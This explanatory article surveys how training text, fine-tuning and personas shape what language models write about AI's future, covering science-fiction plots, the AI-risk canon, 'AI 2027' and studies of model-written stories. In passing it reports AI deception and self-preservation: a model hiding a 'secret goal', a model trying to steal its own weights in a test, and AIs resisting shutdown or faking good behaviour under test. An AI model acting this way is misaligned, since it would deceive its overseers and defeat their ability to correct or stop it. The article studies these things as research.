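# How language models portray the future of AI: the effects of training text and safety tuning

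## How a language model comes to write about AI's future

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a document is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for stories about artificial intelligence, scenarios of how the technology might develop, and forecasts of whether it will end in disaster. A model that answers is describing its own successors, but it produces the answer the same way it produces a recipe or a cover letter. The answer depends partly on the text the model learned from, which includes a great deal of science fiction and argument about the dangers of AI. It also depends on the developer's later training and on the wording of the request.

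Readers can seldom tell from a finished text which of these influences shaped it. A gloomy account of the 2030s could come from novels in the training text or from a user who sounded worried. It helps to follow one request through the whole process: "Write a history of AI from 2027 to 2040."

### Predicting the next piece of text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives every possible next token a probability based on the n tokens before it. To produce a passage, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Because the draw is partly random, one opening can lead to many different texts. Shanahan and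 colleagues picture these texts as paths through a tree that branches at every token. If an early draw puts a laboratory accident in 2029, the model generates the rest of the history from a sequence that includes the accident. A researcher who collects one history per model therefore sees only one of the many that each model could produce.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first training stage. The model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Researchers call the result a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, point out that pretraining teaches more than grammar. They give the example of a story about two former colleagues who want the same job. To continue it well, the model needs some representation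 of what each of them wants and knows.

The effect of training text on a model's picture of the future is easiest to see when the text is unusual. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reported that the model's picture of 2026 had railroads across a Europe of a billion people and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. Its answer on the prospect of a second world war included the claim that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", followed by a warning about "smouldering animosities". None of this concerns AI, and the conversational version of talkie had some later training, but the example illustrates a pretraining prior, meaning the continuations that pretraining alone makes likely in a given kind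 of text. A present-day model is trained on web text, so its picture of the future can draw on the AI futures that people have already imagined there.

A base model might not produce anything useful in response to the request for a history, because it would continue the sentence as the start of some document, which could be a list of essay questions. Marks and colleagues sent the words "Please write me a poem about cats" to Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued with the closing brackets and metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for computer code, as though the request had been a line inside such a file. Claude Opus 4.6 is a fully trained commercial product, but outside the chat format it still behaved much like a base model.

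Suppose instead that the base model receives a title, "A History of AI, 2027–2040", and a first line. It will continue in the manner of similar documents in its training text, all of which were written before the events they describe and are therefore novels, forecasts, satires or thought experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that models of the time, when asked for text from the future, tended to produce what a present-day article would contain if it claimed to come from the future. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used "today" to mean the real present rather than the date in the prompt. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic (an article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100), and Hubinger and colleagues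 claimed only a weak belief that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. Those models are now out of date, but the problem is harder to remove, since no model's training text contains a genuine document from 2040.

Small cues in a prompt change the genre a model writes in. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed. When Hubinger and colleagues added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that it was presenting a full solution, though the new text was no more likely to contain one. By the same logic, a history of AI "from a textbook printed in 2041" and one "from a paperback thriller" are different requests, even if the user means the same thing by both.

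### From base model to assistant

Developers turn a base model into a chat model, the kind the public uses, through post-training, also called tuning. The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out a three-step method. First, people write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on those. Next, labelers compare several outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reference text *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on example answers as standard practice and as the stage that sets the format later stages build on.

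Each of these steps can affect how the model writes a history of AI from 2027 to 2040. If the example answers to questions about the future all have headings and a balanced last paragraph, the model will pick up that format. If labelers mildly prefer a history that ends in recovery to one that ends in ruin, the reward model will learn the preference, and reinforcement learning can spread it to prompts that no labeler saw. This can happen even if the labelers have no opinion about AI and simply like cheerful endings. A judge's taste also affected Talkie, whose training collection stopped in 1930. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to rate Talkie's answers, and an earlier version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles".

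Post-training also gives the model a character, the assistant persona, with a name, a manner and values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. It also reports a widespread hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many personas in its training text, and that post-training then assembles the assistant from fragments of them. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this idea. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story. Because the character is an AI, it carries associations with fictional AIs, and Anthropic names HAL 9000 (the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and the Terminator.

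Studies of models' internal activity give some evidence for this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) located patterns of activity that correspond to four character traits in OLMo-3, an open model. The patterns were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how the traits were expressed without erasing the patterns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a similar pattern for the default assistant persona, and found that models can drift away from that persona when a prompt pushes them to or during certain ordinary conversations. Neither paper examined writing about AI's future, but they make it plausible that a model writes a history of AI as the assistant by default, and that a different framing or a long conversation can lead it to write as another persona.

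A coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on storytelling. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads, or request a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about even odds. So tuning had changed which events the model described, even when it was not writing as the assistant. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the same preference would also affect the plot of a novel about AI. Marks and colleagues give several explanations of the result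 without choosing between them. They also say they do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers, or whether heavier post-training will weaken it.

The user's prompt also affects what a model writes about AI's future. Engadget's editors had ChatGPT write a guest article at the end of 2023 for *This is the future of generative AI, according to generative AI*. The article lists five dangers and five exciting possibilities, each under its own heading, and concludes that generative AI is "a double-edged sword". The prompt had requested both negative and positive outcomes, so the balance came from the editors and doesn't show that ChatGPT was unwilling to commit itself. They had also requested real-world examples, but ChatGPT supplied no real ones, so the article's vagueness is better evidence of how ChatGPT wrote at the time than its balance is.

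### Stories, scenarios and probabilities

The request for a history doesn't specify whether the user wants a story, a scenario or a probability, and studies of AI futures often fail to distinguish the three. A story has to hold a reader's interest, but its events may be unlikely. A scenario is meant to be plausible, with each step following from the last. A probability is a number attached to an outcome, without a plot. Scenarios fit what Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, calls foresight, which explores a range of possible futures, including unexpected ones, rather than prediction, which can yield one likely outcome.

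Confusing how convincing a scenario is with how probable it is leads to bad inferences. In a scenario of ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, every step looks sensible, but the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A model can therefore write a convincing account of an AI takeover and put the chance of one at 5% without contradicting itself.

The number of a model's stories that end in catastrophe doesn't by itself show what probability the model gives to catastrophe, because it also depends on what kind of story the model is writing. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to catastrophe by 2040, and a researcher has it write a hundred histories of the years until then. About ten should end in catastrophe if each history is a random draw from what the model expects. None should if each is meant to be the single most likely course of events, and ninety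 might if readers want suspense.

The form of a request can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on events of 2022, after the models' training text ended in September 2021. They asked for each prediction both directly and as a scene, set later, in which somebody recounts the event as past, and ran each prompt a hundred times. In the scenes, GPT-4 correctly named Will Smith as the Academy Award winner for best actor every time and Jessica Chastain as best actress 42% of the time, but it got best picture wrong. Answers to direct questions about the awards were much less accurate, often worse than random guessing. The models gave no answer to direct questions about monthly inflation and unemployment, but they readily supplied figures for a scene in which Jerome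 Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech.

Pham and Cunningham suspected, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making outright predictions. To check for leaked knowledge, they also tested the models on lottery numbers and basketball results, which the models failed to predict under either kind of prompt. The experiment did not cover AI's future and the models are old, but it shows that a model that refuses or replies blandly when asked "What will happen?" may still be able to make a forecast.

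### What bias is measured against

To call a portrayal biased is to compare it with something, and four comparisons are available.

The first possible baseline for measuring a model's bias is human writing. A researcher gives people and models the same prompt and compares the results. This shows what the model adds or leaves out, but not whether the human texts are accurate. A model that wrote about robot uprisings as often as novelists do would count as unbiased, even if novels are a poor guide to the 2030s.

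Expert opinion is the more natural standard for judging the probabilities a model gives. But experts on AI disagree widely, so the result depends on which experts the researcher surveyed and when. A model may also match the expert views in its training text but miss what experts have concluded since.

Checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other doesn't require an outside authority. For example, the probability of a catastrophe by 2040 cannot exceed the probability of one by 2050, so a model that gives the earlier date a higher probability has made a mistake, regardless of what happens. Passing such tests proves little about accuracy, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

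The remaining test is to compare a forecast with what later happened, but most of a history running to 2040 can't be checked this way yet. Even afterwards, one outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% was wrong. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they describe, a risk that Pérez-Ortiz raises. Testing models on past events avoids the wait, but it requires training text with nothing from after a chosen date, which is hard to get. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's collection for anachronisms, but the model still had some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

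The same output can seem more or less accurate depending on what it is compared with. The inflation figures GPT-4 gave in Powell's fictional speech matched consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey rather well, but they were further from actual inflation. Claims that a model is too gloomy or too hopeful about AI are likewise unclear until someone specifies the comparison.

### Portrayal and conduct

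Everything so far concerns portrayal, which is what a model writes about AI. Conduct is what a model does or chooses when it is the AI in the situation. Marks and colleagues report a case that involves some of both. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep quiet about them. Then it gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

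Writing about AI takeover often features a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded such a goal, and think it likely that the model filled in the blank with the kind of secret AIs have in stories. On that reading, the paperclip goal is part of how the model portrays AI, while its conduct was the harmless reply it gave. Its conduct would have been much more worrying if it had been running a company's purchasing system and had started ordering wire to make paperclips.

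The line between playing a part and acting for oneself is not always clear. Shanahan and colleagues note that the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a familiar trope, and that a dialogue system will act it out under a suitable prompt. They add that the distinction starts to look moot once the system can send email or use other tools. An email sent in character still reaches a real person. But a dark story isn't always a sign that the model itself is inclined to harm. In a discussion of training, Marks and colleagues compare a child who is praised for bullying, and learns to bully, with a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play, and learns to act. A model that writes a good machine villain because a user wanted one has so far only played a part.

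## What the training text says about AI

A language model that can play a villainous AI learned to do so from human writing. The specific texts are hard to identify because the developers of the best-known models disclose little about their training collections. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, call the task notoriously difficult. Researchers have worked around this by examining open collections, testing what closed models can recite, and analysing the stories themselves.

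### Novels and AI talk in the collection

The training collections that people have been able to examine contain a lot of fiction. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's finding, published in *The Atlantic*, that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model are fiction. Books are only one part of such a collection, which contains far more text from web pages. The training data for OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, already included BookCorpus, a set of about seven thousand novels, many of them romance and fantasy.

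Roland and So compared a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus to see what the novels contributed. They found that fiction markedly changed how the model generates characters, meaning plausible people who do not exist. BERT is a small, old model that fills in missing words, and the comparison did not concern AI characters. Still, an AI with a name and a motive is a character, so the result gives some reason to expect novels to influence how a model writes AI characters.

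Models also memorize some genres much better than others. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, took passages from 571 works of fiction, hid the single character name in each, and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The passages contain almost no clues to the name, and a researcher who tried the task without looking anything up scored 0%. GPT-4 got 23.5% right for science fiction and fantasy, compared with 3.3% for bestsellers and 2.9% for romance. It got 65% for *Frankenstein*, which inspired many later stories about a creation that turns on its maker. Twelve of the twenty in-copyright books on which it scored highest were science fiction or fantasy.

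The likely reason is repetition, since GPT-4's score for a book rose with the number of copies of its sentences on the web. The link was strong for books published before 1928 and weaker for later ones. Chang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 guessed wrong, it favoured names from books it had memorised. These results measure what GPT-4 has memorised, not how it writes about AI, and the category includes *Harry Potter*, which has little to do with computers. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) used the same kind of test on works closer to the subject, which follow the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his statue. GPT models had memorised only some of the literary works but every film and series script in the test.

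Fiction is only part of the training text about AI. For an experiment on models' conduct in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a blocklist to catch general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of a 500-billion-token collection of web text, or about 46 billion tokens. Because this figure combines general discussion with negative portrayals, it doesn't show whether most of the material is hostile to AI.

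### The standard plots of science fiction

In the most cited survey of the subject, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) examined 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will fulfil their desires but fear that humans will then have no use for each other. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn against them. In each pair, whether people feel hope or fear depends on how much control they think they have over the AI. The pairing doesn't mean that hopeful and fearful works are equally common.

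Rebellion is the oldest of the standard plots. In Jewish folklore, golems break free of the people who control them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers overthrowing their makers, and Skynet, a military computer network, does the same in the *Terminator* films. According to Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of a book Dihal co-edited, she reads these stories as much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools, and not really as stories about technology.

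In fiction, an AI's rebellion often starts when it refuses to be shut down. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts after learning that they mean to disconnect him. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, launches a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. The machine usually has a motive that an audience can understand, such as fear of death or loyalty to a mission.

The seductive android goes back to the myth of Pygmalion's statue. In the film *Ex Machina*, a robot named Ava wins the sympathy of the man who is testing her and uses it to escape. In Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, humanoid machines influence people throughout society by appealing to their emotions. The machines in these stories are dangerous even without weapons because they can persuade people.

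The benevolent machine ruler is the least frightening of these figures, at least at first. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast artificial minds run a civilisation where nobody has to work and most citizens are content. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", however, robots protect people so thoroughly that the people have nothing left to do. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a defence computer takes control of the world and announces that this is for humanity's good.

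These plots are hard to count. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected 565 pages of synopses of 113 films about robots or AI and used software to group passages by vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", held 27.07% of the text that the software could classify. "Support", in which AI helps the heroes, held 22.11%. Both figures are shares of synopsis text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The groups also reflect the kind of scene as much as the kind of machine. The typical words of the antagonist group include "door", "gun", "truck" and "run", which are common in thrillers generally, while the support group consists largely of *Star Wars*. *2001* was placed in a group about institutions, and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human beings, in one about rules. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI is the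 enemy, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) used a different method and found a friendlier picture. Experts from a Japanese science-fiction writers' association helped to choose 115 fictional AIs and rated their traits. The AIs fell into four types: humanlike characters, simple machines, "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, and infrastructure such as networks that run a city. Average friendliness towards humans, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.56 for buddies (a group that includes HAL) to 0.84 for humanlike characters. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* also reports that fiction portrays AI as a supporter, companion and sometimes equal partner.

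These studies conflict less than they seem to. Osawa and colleagues wanted variety, so when several AIs were similar they kept the original, and one rebellious robot could represent all its imitators. Their sample is also almost entirely Japanese and American. A training collection includes the imitators too, along with plot summaries, reviews and fan forums, and repetition seems to be what makes a model memorize a book. Fiction has a wide range of AI characters, but a model probably encounters a few of them far more often than the rest.

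### The AI-risk canon and "AI 2027"

The AI-risk canon is the body of books, papers, forum posts and scenarios arguing that advanced AI could escape human control. Its plot runs roughly as follows. AI systems become good enough at AI research to help build their successors, so progress speeds up and people can no longer check the work closely. Training rewards a system for its behavior, so the system can acquire a goal that its developers did not intend. It then has reason to hide the goal, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. Once it is powerful enough to win, it stops pretending and takes over.

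The argument depends most on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same sub-goals. A system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better by staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing changes to their goals. The machine in the canon resists shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. It needs no fear, malice or consciousness to do this, whereas HAL in *2001* seems afraid to die.

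Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and write 4,174 multiple-choice questions based on the risks described there. In one question, an AI finds a way to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. In others, it can fake good behaviour during a test or use a private notepad to plot against its training. One source passage deals with human misuse and proposes a kill switch in case people use AI to stage a coup. Because a model wrote the questions to a brief, they can't be used to measure how common each theme is, but they do show how much of this literature consists of situations in which an AI faces a choice.

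"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, turned the argument into a story with a timeline. An invented American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems that take over more and more of its research. Agent-4, one of the later systems, pursues its own goals. Tice and colleagues quote a passage in which Agent-4 has to design its successor safely and treats the problem as "how to make Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4?" The story splits after evidence of Agent-4's disloyalty emerges. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China, and the AIs win the trust of governments and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company cuts Agent-4 off and rebuilds its systems so that humans can follow their reasoning. People survive and grow rich, though a small committee holds enormous power.

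The two endings of "AI 2027" share the same story up to the point where they split, so even the good ending includes a treacherous AI. A model trained on "AI 2027" has probably also been trained on arguments against it. An article that rejects this kind of story usually has to retell it first, so critics also add to the number of times the sequence appears in the training text.

Experts disagree about whether the sequence is right. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers rejected the second claim much more firmly than academics did. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or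 had only heard the name. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. They still show that the canon is a specialist literature with disputed premises, so a model's fluent retelling of its plot does not necessarily reflect what the field believes.

### Why good futures are harder to tell

A story needs something to go wrong. Isaac Asimov gave his robots laws that forbid them to harm people, then wrote many stories in which the laws lead to trouble. Dihal writes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" In a lecture, Dihal adds a reason for conflict that is specific to stories about AI. A machine that could fulfil our greatest hopes would need humanlike qualities, and those qualities would give it enough autonomy to refuse.

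Writers who try to tell hopeful stories about AI run into the same difficulty. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a scriptwriting contest for stories in which AI serves people fairly. The winning entry is set in a town where AI meets everyone's needs equally, and a murder sets off the plot. The contest's backers include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology. Emilia Javorsky of the institute recalls that when the group began discussing AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

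Nonfiction has a milder version of the problem. Fergnani's *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future* compares how the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes good and bad AI futures. Harari gives specific details of the bad future, such as a refrigerator that knows you better than your partner does, but only vague suggestions about global cooperation for the good one. This is one essayist's reading of a few speakers, and Fergnani also finds optimists, among them Ray Kurzweil, who neglect the ways things could go badly. A plausible reason for the difference in detail is that a catastrophe can be told as a chain of events with a culprit and a date, while success mostly consists of things that keep working, such as a thousand hospitals running slightly better, which are harder to dramatize.

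Language models learn by predicting text, so the level of detail in gloomy and hopeful works about AI matters as well as the number of each. If the bad futures in a model's training text have characters and turning points while the good ones are lists of benefits, the model has better material for writing a convincing catastrophe, though this doesn't make a catastrophe more probable.

### When a familiar plot is also true

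An AI danger can resemble a film plot and still be real. Fergnani comes close to dismissing a danger for this resemblance when he objects that the psychologist John Vervaeke, by calling language models "machines", taps into a science-fiction allegory of a superior being crushing our civilisation. The allegory may explain why a fear is vivid, but it doesn't show that the feared event won't happen. Fergnani's better argument, in the same essay, addresses the prediction itself. He points out that people who predict extinction seldom spell out the sequence of events that would lead to it. "AI 2027" tries to meet this objection by describing such a sequence, and readers can then dispute the individual steps.

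Some reports that resemble science fiction come from experiments. For example, the question about an AI that can copy itself to an outside server is based on a research report passage that Tice and colleagues reproduce. In that report, researchers tested whether a model would act against Anthropic's wishes and found that it tried to steal its own weights, the internal numbers that make up the model, when they gave it an easy opportunity. A machine trying to escape its makers is an old science fiction plot, but the report describes an observation, and readers who doubt it can check the experiment.

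The details match the films less closely than the outline does. The researchers had provided the opportunity, and an attempt during a test is not an escape. Another passage that Tice and colleagues reproduce describes a model that, under one of the conditions tested, never took any of the various honeypots (staged chances to misbehave) it was given. The first result therefore does not confirm the whole sequence of the canon, and certainly not its last step, but its resemblance to fiction is no reason to doubt it.

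Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human online and claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls his version "wildly misleading", citing transcripts of the experiment.

Resemblance to fiction is evidence against a report about AI only if false reports resemble fiction more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of false reports resemble a well-known plot and 40% of true ones do. A reader who gave a report a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 40% after noticing the resemblance. That is a modest change, and one good document could reverse it. Similarly, a model's takeover scenario may be unoriginal if it borrows from *Terminator*, but its plausibility depends on the steps it describes.

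### What a training cutoff does to "the future"

A model's training cutoff is the date when its pretraining text ends. Anything later is in the future for the model, including events that the user remembers. For example, a user might ask a model in October 2026 for a history of AI from 2027 to 2040. If the model's cutoff is the end of 2025, its training text may include "AI 2027" and all of the *Terminator* scripts, but no account of anything that happened in 2026. If a country had passed the first law of a new kind on AI that spring, the model could only extrapolate or reuse a plot, so its history might date the first such law to 2029. If the user brought up the law, the model could treat it as fiction, much as an older model rejected news excerpts dated after its own cutoff.

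Training text also covers the months just before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. A collection that ends in December 2025 holds far more about 2022 than about autumn 2025. A model may therefore give a wrong account of how far AI had advanced by the cutoff. It may also treat the present date as close to the cutoff, in which case its forecast for "the next five years" starts too early.

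Training text still contains old forecasts after they go out of date. Field mentions a large survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and warns that results even a few years old may no longer hold. A model can be trained on that survey, later and shorter estimates, and decades of novels set in years that have already passed. Next-token prediction doesn't train it to favor the most recent. The timelines in its answers may therefore lag behind current opinion even if the developer did nothing to make it cautious.

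A search tool helps with facts because it can add this month's news to the prompt. But that adds only a few pages, and the model still continues such stories using patterns from its older training text. Training cutoffs also complicate research. If a 2026 model writes darker scenarios than a 2024 model from the same developer, the developer may have changed its tuning, or the newer model's training text may include two more years of news.

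## Studies of the stories models write

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than a third of some 500,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, involved fiction, including original stories, role-play and fan fiction. Several research teams have compared machine-written stories with human ones to identify patterns in the models' writing. Most studied fiction in general, so their results apply to stories about AI only if the same patterns appear there. The exception is *Experimental Narratives*, in which every story involves an artificial human.

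### Love stories about an artificial human

For *Experimental Narratives*, Nina Beguš asked people and models to continue the same two story openings. Both start with "A human created an artificial human." In one, the creator then falls in love with the creation, and in the other a second human does. Beguš collected 250 stories from American crowdworkers in June 2019, before they could have used a chatbot to write them, and 80 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023. She added 50 from Meta's Llama 3 70B in May 2024. All three models are now old, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

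Beguš coded the stories for theme, each character's role and gender, and the relationships between characters. She then used logistic regression to estimate how much factors such as the choice of opening changed the odds of an outcome. The crowdworkers gave their characters a wider range of races than the models did, but mostly because they were asked about race in a questionnaire about their stories, which the models did not fill in. Very few of the crowdworkers' stories described anyone's race.

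The human stories were more varied. Twenty-five dealt with loneliness and eleven with grief, and one described a war with robots. In another, a woman and a man each build a perfect partner, and the two creations meet while shopping and leave together. The GPT stories were so alike that Beguš could hardly tell some of them apart. Love between human and machine seldom failed in them. They typically opened with "Once upon a time" and a brilliant inventor in a futuristic city, then described society's doubts about the romance, and ended with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries".

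The models kept science fiction's conventions of the obsessive genius and the flawless creation. Violence between humans and humanoids, which is common in films, was a theme only in the human stories. The traditional pairing of a male maker and a female creation was also less common in the models' stories. Women built the artificial human in 25% of the GPT stories, compared with 10% of the human ones, and Llama 3 on its default settings wrote no male creators. Beguš assumes that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. If so, a developer can change who plays a part in an old plot without changing the plot.

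Beguš judged the GPT stories cheerful from her own reading and did not count endings. She describes Llama 3's conclusions as similarly positive about technology, but the Llama story she prints at length leaves the fate of all three characters "in the balance". The prompts also set up romances, and the same models might have written much darker stories if prompted about a military AI that refuses to shut down. Default settings also affect the results. Beguš cites a version of GPT-4 that an experienced user had customised for fiction, and judges its stories as good as the better human ones in her collection.

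### Plot and character in newer models

The fullest evidence on newer models concerns fiction in general. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 human short stories from anthologies. A model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five chat models wrote their own versions from the prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

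To compare plots rather than wording, the researchers had GPT-5.1 reduce 600 of the stories to structured outlines, list how the versions of each story differed, and turn the differences into 304 questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. One question, for example, was whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the plot. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions for all 61,608 stories. Two people checked 240 of its answers. One agreed with 92% of them and the other with 80%, and the two agreed with each other on 77%. Gemini was about as consistent with the human readers as they were with each other, although some of the stories it judged were its own.

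Some of the largest differences concern how a story is built and how it resolves:

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophical questions | 34% | 59% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The plot resolves through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
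| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

A classifier that used only answers to questions about a story's narrative, not its style, distinguished human from machine stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (the average of its scores on the two groups). When Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés and overwritten passages from 278 of its own stories, the plots stayed much the same, and the score for those stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

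If these habits carry over to stories about AI, a model will tend to write a single plotline that a hero's decision resolves and the narrator explains. This form suits a story about an engineer deciding whether to switch off a machine better than it suits the AI-risk canon, where disaster often comes from competition between companies or governments that nobody fully controls. A model can write about that kind of competition on request, but by default it seems to favour stories like the engineer's.

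Russell and colleagues counted a feature as a core difference only if it separated human from machine stories by a set minimum, so the table leaves out everything that people and models do alike. Science fiction was one of the genres in the collection, and the classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly between genres. The researchers did not report separate results for stories about AI.

The five models' stories also differ from one another. Events escalate least in Claude's stories, which tend to end quietly, often with an epilogue. GPT-5.4's stories use gossip to move the plot and overturn the reader's expectations more often than the other models' stories do. Those by DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi are harder to tell apart. Even so, the models' stories resemble each other more than they resemble the human ones.

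### Atmosphere in place of action

Setting shows a similar gap, at least in English. For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first sentence and genre of an out-of-copyright book and had them write four chapters. They collected 1,000 English and 1,000 German stories per model. The models were GPT 4.1, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3.2 and Gemma 3, most of them older than those in *StoryScope*.

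A classifier sorted every sentence by the kind of space it describes. In "action space" characters move and use things, as when someone drags a chair to the window. In "perceived space" the surroundings create a mood, and in "visual space" a character looks at them from a fixed position. "Descriptive space" gives the layout without anyone's viewpoint, and a fifth category covers sentences with no setting. The classifier matched human labels on 78% of a test sample of machine-written sentences, close to the 79% on which two human annotators agreed.

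In the first fifteen sentences, about 19% of human-written sentences described perceived space, compared with about 47% of GPT 4.1's sentences in English and 38% in German. One of the books was Frank Norris's *McTeague*, in which the hero eats his Sunday dinner, stops for beer and walks back to his office. In GPT 4.1's version, he stays at the table under a "sullen" sky while the narration describes the light, the smells and the other customers.

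All four models wrote more perceived space than human authors throughout the English stories. In German, only GPT 4.1 did so consistently, while the other three mostly matched the human level or fell below it. Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest that human raters may have rewarded atmospheric prose during tuning, but the German results show that any such effect depends on the language. The human-written books are also old (the English ones date from 1800 to 1920), so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models differ from contemporary novelists.

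The study did not examine stories about AI separately, but it suggests that anyone rating them as hopeful or frightening should be careful. A humming server room under a dark sky can make a story feel threatening even if nothing bad happens in it. For such a story, scoring the mood of the sentences will give a different result from counting harmful events.

### Conflict and tension

Science fiction by language models seems to contain less hostility than science fiction by people. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models with 168 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The study represented each story as a network, with a line between any two characters who appear in the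 same short passage. A line scores +1 if a classifier rates the two characters' shared passages as positive in tone, and −1 if it rates them as negative.

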